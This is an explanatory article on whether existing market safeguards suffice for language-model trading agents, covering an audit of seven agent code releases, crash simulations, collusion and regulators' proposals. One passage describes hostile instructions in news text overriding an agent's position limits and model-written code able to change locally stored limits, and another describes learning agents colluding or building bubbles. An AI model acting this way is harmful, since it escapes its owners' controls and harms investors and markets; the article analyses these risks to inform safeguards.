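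Trading pauses have had side effects before. On 24 August 2015, US price bands for individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds struggled to do so while some of those shares weren't trading.

### What published agents contain

These controls can help only if the software includes them. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, seven of which had published their code. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each of the seven releases three times and label the safeguards, citing the lines of code that supported each label. They also checked the most important parts with ordinary pattern-matching software. The three readings agreed on 89% of the ratings.

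None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report, and no software acts on it. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never runs. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither. None of the 15 papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond.

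The audit treats the lack of a stop-loss as a weakness, but the simulation suggests that a stop-loss that sells would be worse than none. The lack of position limits is a clearer weakness.

Real agents still trade within limits. The seven releases are research prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, and anyone who connects one to a brokerage account comes under that broker's checks. Robinhood's agents, for example, can spend only the money in their own account, whatever the model writes. But a copied design adds no protection beyond what the broker provides. Firms with their own systems may not be much better protected. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

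The security of a limit also depends on where it runs. An instruction such as "never hold more than 2% in one share" is only text to a language model, and hostile text in a news story can override it. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which such hidden instructions succeeded in 11% to 30% of attempts against three leading models from early 2026. Two of the audited releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, also run model-written code directly on the owner's computer. That code could change a limit stored on the same computer. A limit enforced by the broker is safer because the agent can't change it.

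### Orders that pass every check

A single agent's sale in the headline crash would pass all the standard checks. The customer already owns the 300 shares, so selling them uses no credit. The order is worth $30,000, an ordinary size, and it moves the price by 12 cents, well inside any price collar. The agent sends one order in four minutes and makes fewer than 100 decisions in a trading day, so it never reaches a message cap designed for high-frequency programs. The harm comes from about 370 such orders in four minutes, together worth over $11 million, in a thinly traded share.

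If the agents use several brokers, no single broker sees all their orders. A broker that handles all the agents could add up their orders, but the Market Access Rule mainly covers orders that the broker or its customer can't afford, or that look like errors. It doesn't require a broker to compare its customers' combined sales with what the market can absorb. Kohli's limit on agents' joint share of trading volume makes roughly that comparison.

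Trades that are each permitted have done damage together before. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, the committee said that leveraged funds had worsened recent falls in South Korean shares. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of an index holds $200 of shares for every $100 of investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the shares are worth $190 and the investors' money is down to $90, so the fund has to sell $10 of shares to get back to a ratio of two. Funds like this all sell on the same day, even though each is doing what its documents promise.

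Collusion gets past order limits for a different reason. Colluding learners trade too little. In the earlier example of an asset worth $112, each cartel member buys 3,000 shares, fewer than it would if the two competed. A cap of 3,000 shares per trader would enforce the collusion, because neither could buy more. Trading pauses don't help either, because learners that hold back keep price moves small. A bubble built by planning learners might eventually trigger a pause, but perhaps only after they have sold to the trend followers.

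Order checks and pauses are useful against sudden mistakes and sudden price falls, but limits on individual orders cannot detect slow collusion. To find it, a supervisor would have to compare traders' profits and responses over long periods.

### What authorities propose

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, suggested in June 2026 that markets might need a new kind of guardrail. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, she raised two questions for Project Logos (Breeden, 2026). The first was whether something like circuit breakers or kill switches should limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The second was whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives.

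Market-wide circuit breakers already stop trading when prices fall, so a new guardrail would help only if it responded to a different signal, such as agents' combined selling or a known fault in one model. Using either signal would require knowing which model produced which orders. European rules already require exchanges to be able to identify algorithmic orders and tell the algorithms apart. Adding the name of the foundation model would be a modest extension, though the label could become misleading if the provider updated the model without notice.

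Switching off every agent on a faulty model would also switch off those that were buying. A safeguard that traders know about can also encourage them to sell before it takes effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and many observers blamed a rush to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended it.

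Breeden also doubted that people could supervise agents one action at a time, and said that existing frameworks were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents". If 400 agents each made a decision every four minutes, they would make 100 decisions a minute, and checking each one for ten seconds would take about 17 people working continuously. People who approve a long run of sensible proposals also tend to stop reading them carefully. A person can more realistically set the limits, watch the totals and use the kill switch.

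In its November assessment, the Financial Policy Committee wanted safeguards to grow with the authority that firms give their agents, according to Business Quarter. It also raised unresolved questions about who is liable, and who compensates whom, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Some financial institutions have responded to consumers' agents by restricting outside software's access to customer accounts. In its published record, the committee mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to keep autonomous agents to their developers' and users' goals, as well as outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft that affected many firms at once. A kill switch that depends on the same cloud provider as the agents could fail at the same time as the systems that staff use to monitor the agents.

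*12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted in June on good practices for adopting AI and published 12 of them in October. They all concern what happens inside one institution, including management oversight, testing and incident handling. The board has also warned that common models and data could make many institutions behave alike, but an institution can follow good practice on testing and oversight and still not know that its competitors' agents are about to sell the same share.

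In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI agents on registered brokerages. Wang and Saxena quote the letter's concern about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not compel Atkins to answer.

In May 2026 Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, mapped the controls used in high-frequency trading onto AI agents. Many of them carry over easily. A cap on order size limits the damage from one bad decision, a repetition limit stops an agent stuck in a loop, and a kill switch removes an agent's permission to trade. Speed limits are less useful because language-model agents do damage slowly.

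### Are the existing rules enough?

The Bank of England maintained for years that existing safeguards were adequate, according to a Reuters report that described Breeden's speech as a possible change of approach (Seers, 2026). There is a good case for the older view, because the rules apply to orders, whatever produces them, and so don't go out of date each time a company releases a new model. European supervisors already apply them even where a person approves each order. Wang and Saxena's results also support this view, since the controls that worked best were simple, used only information that a broker already has, and didn't depend on the agents being slow or different from one another.

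But the law doesn't require those particular controls. A broker can satisfy the Market Access Rule with credit limits and error checks, and an EU firm can satisfy RTS 6 with order caps and a kill switch that a person has to decide to use. Neither has to freeze its agents after a sharp fall in price. The simulated freeze covered every agent, but a voluntary one would cover only some. If one broker froze its 200 agents and another left its 200 running, the running agents would be enough to crash the market in about 92% of headline runs. The first broker's customers would keep their shares through the fall and probably lose little, but stop-loss orders elsewhere in the market would still trigger.
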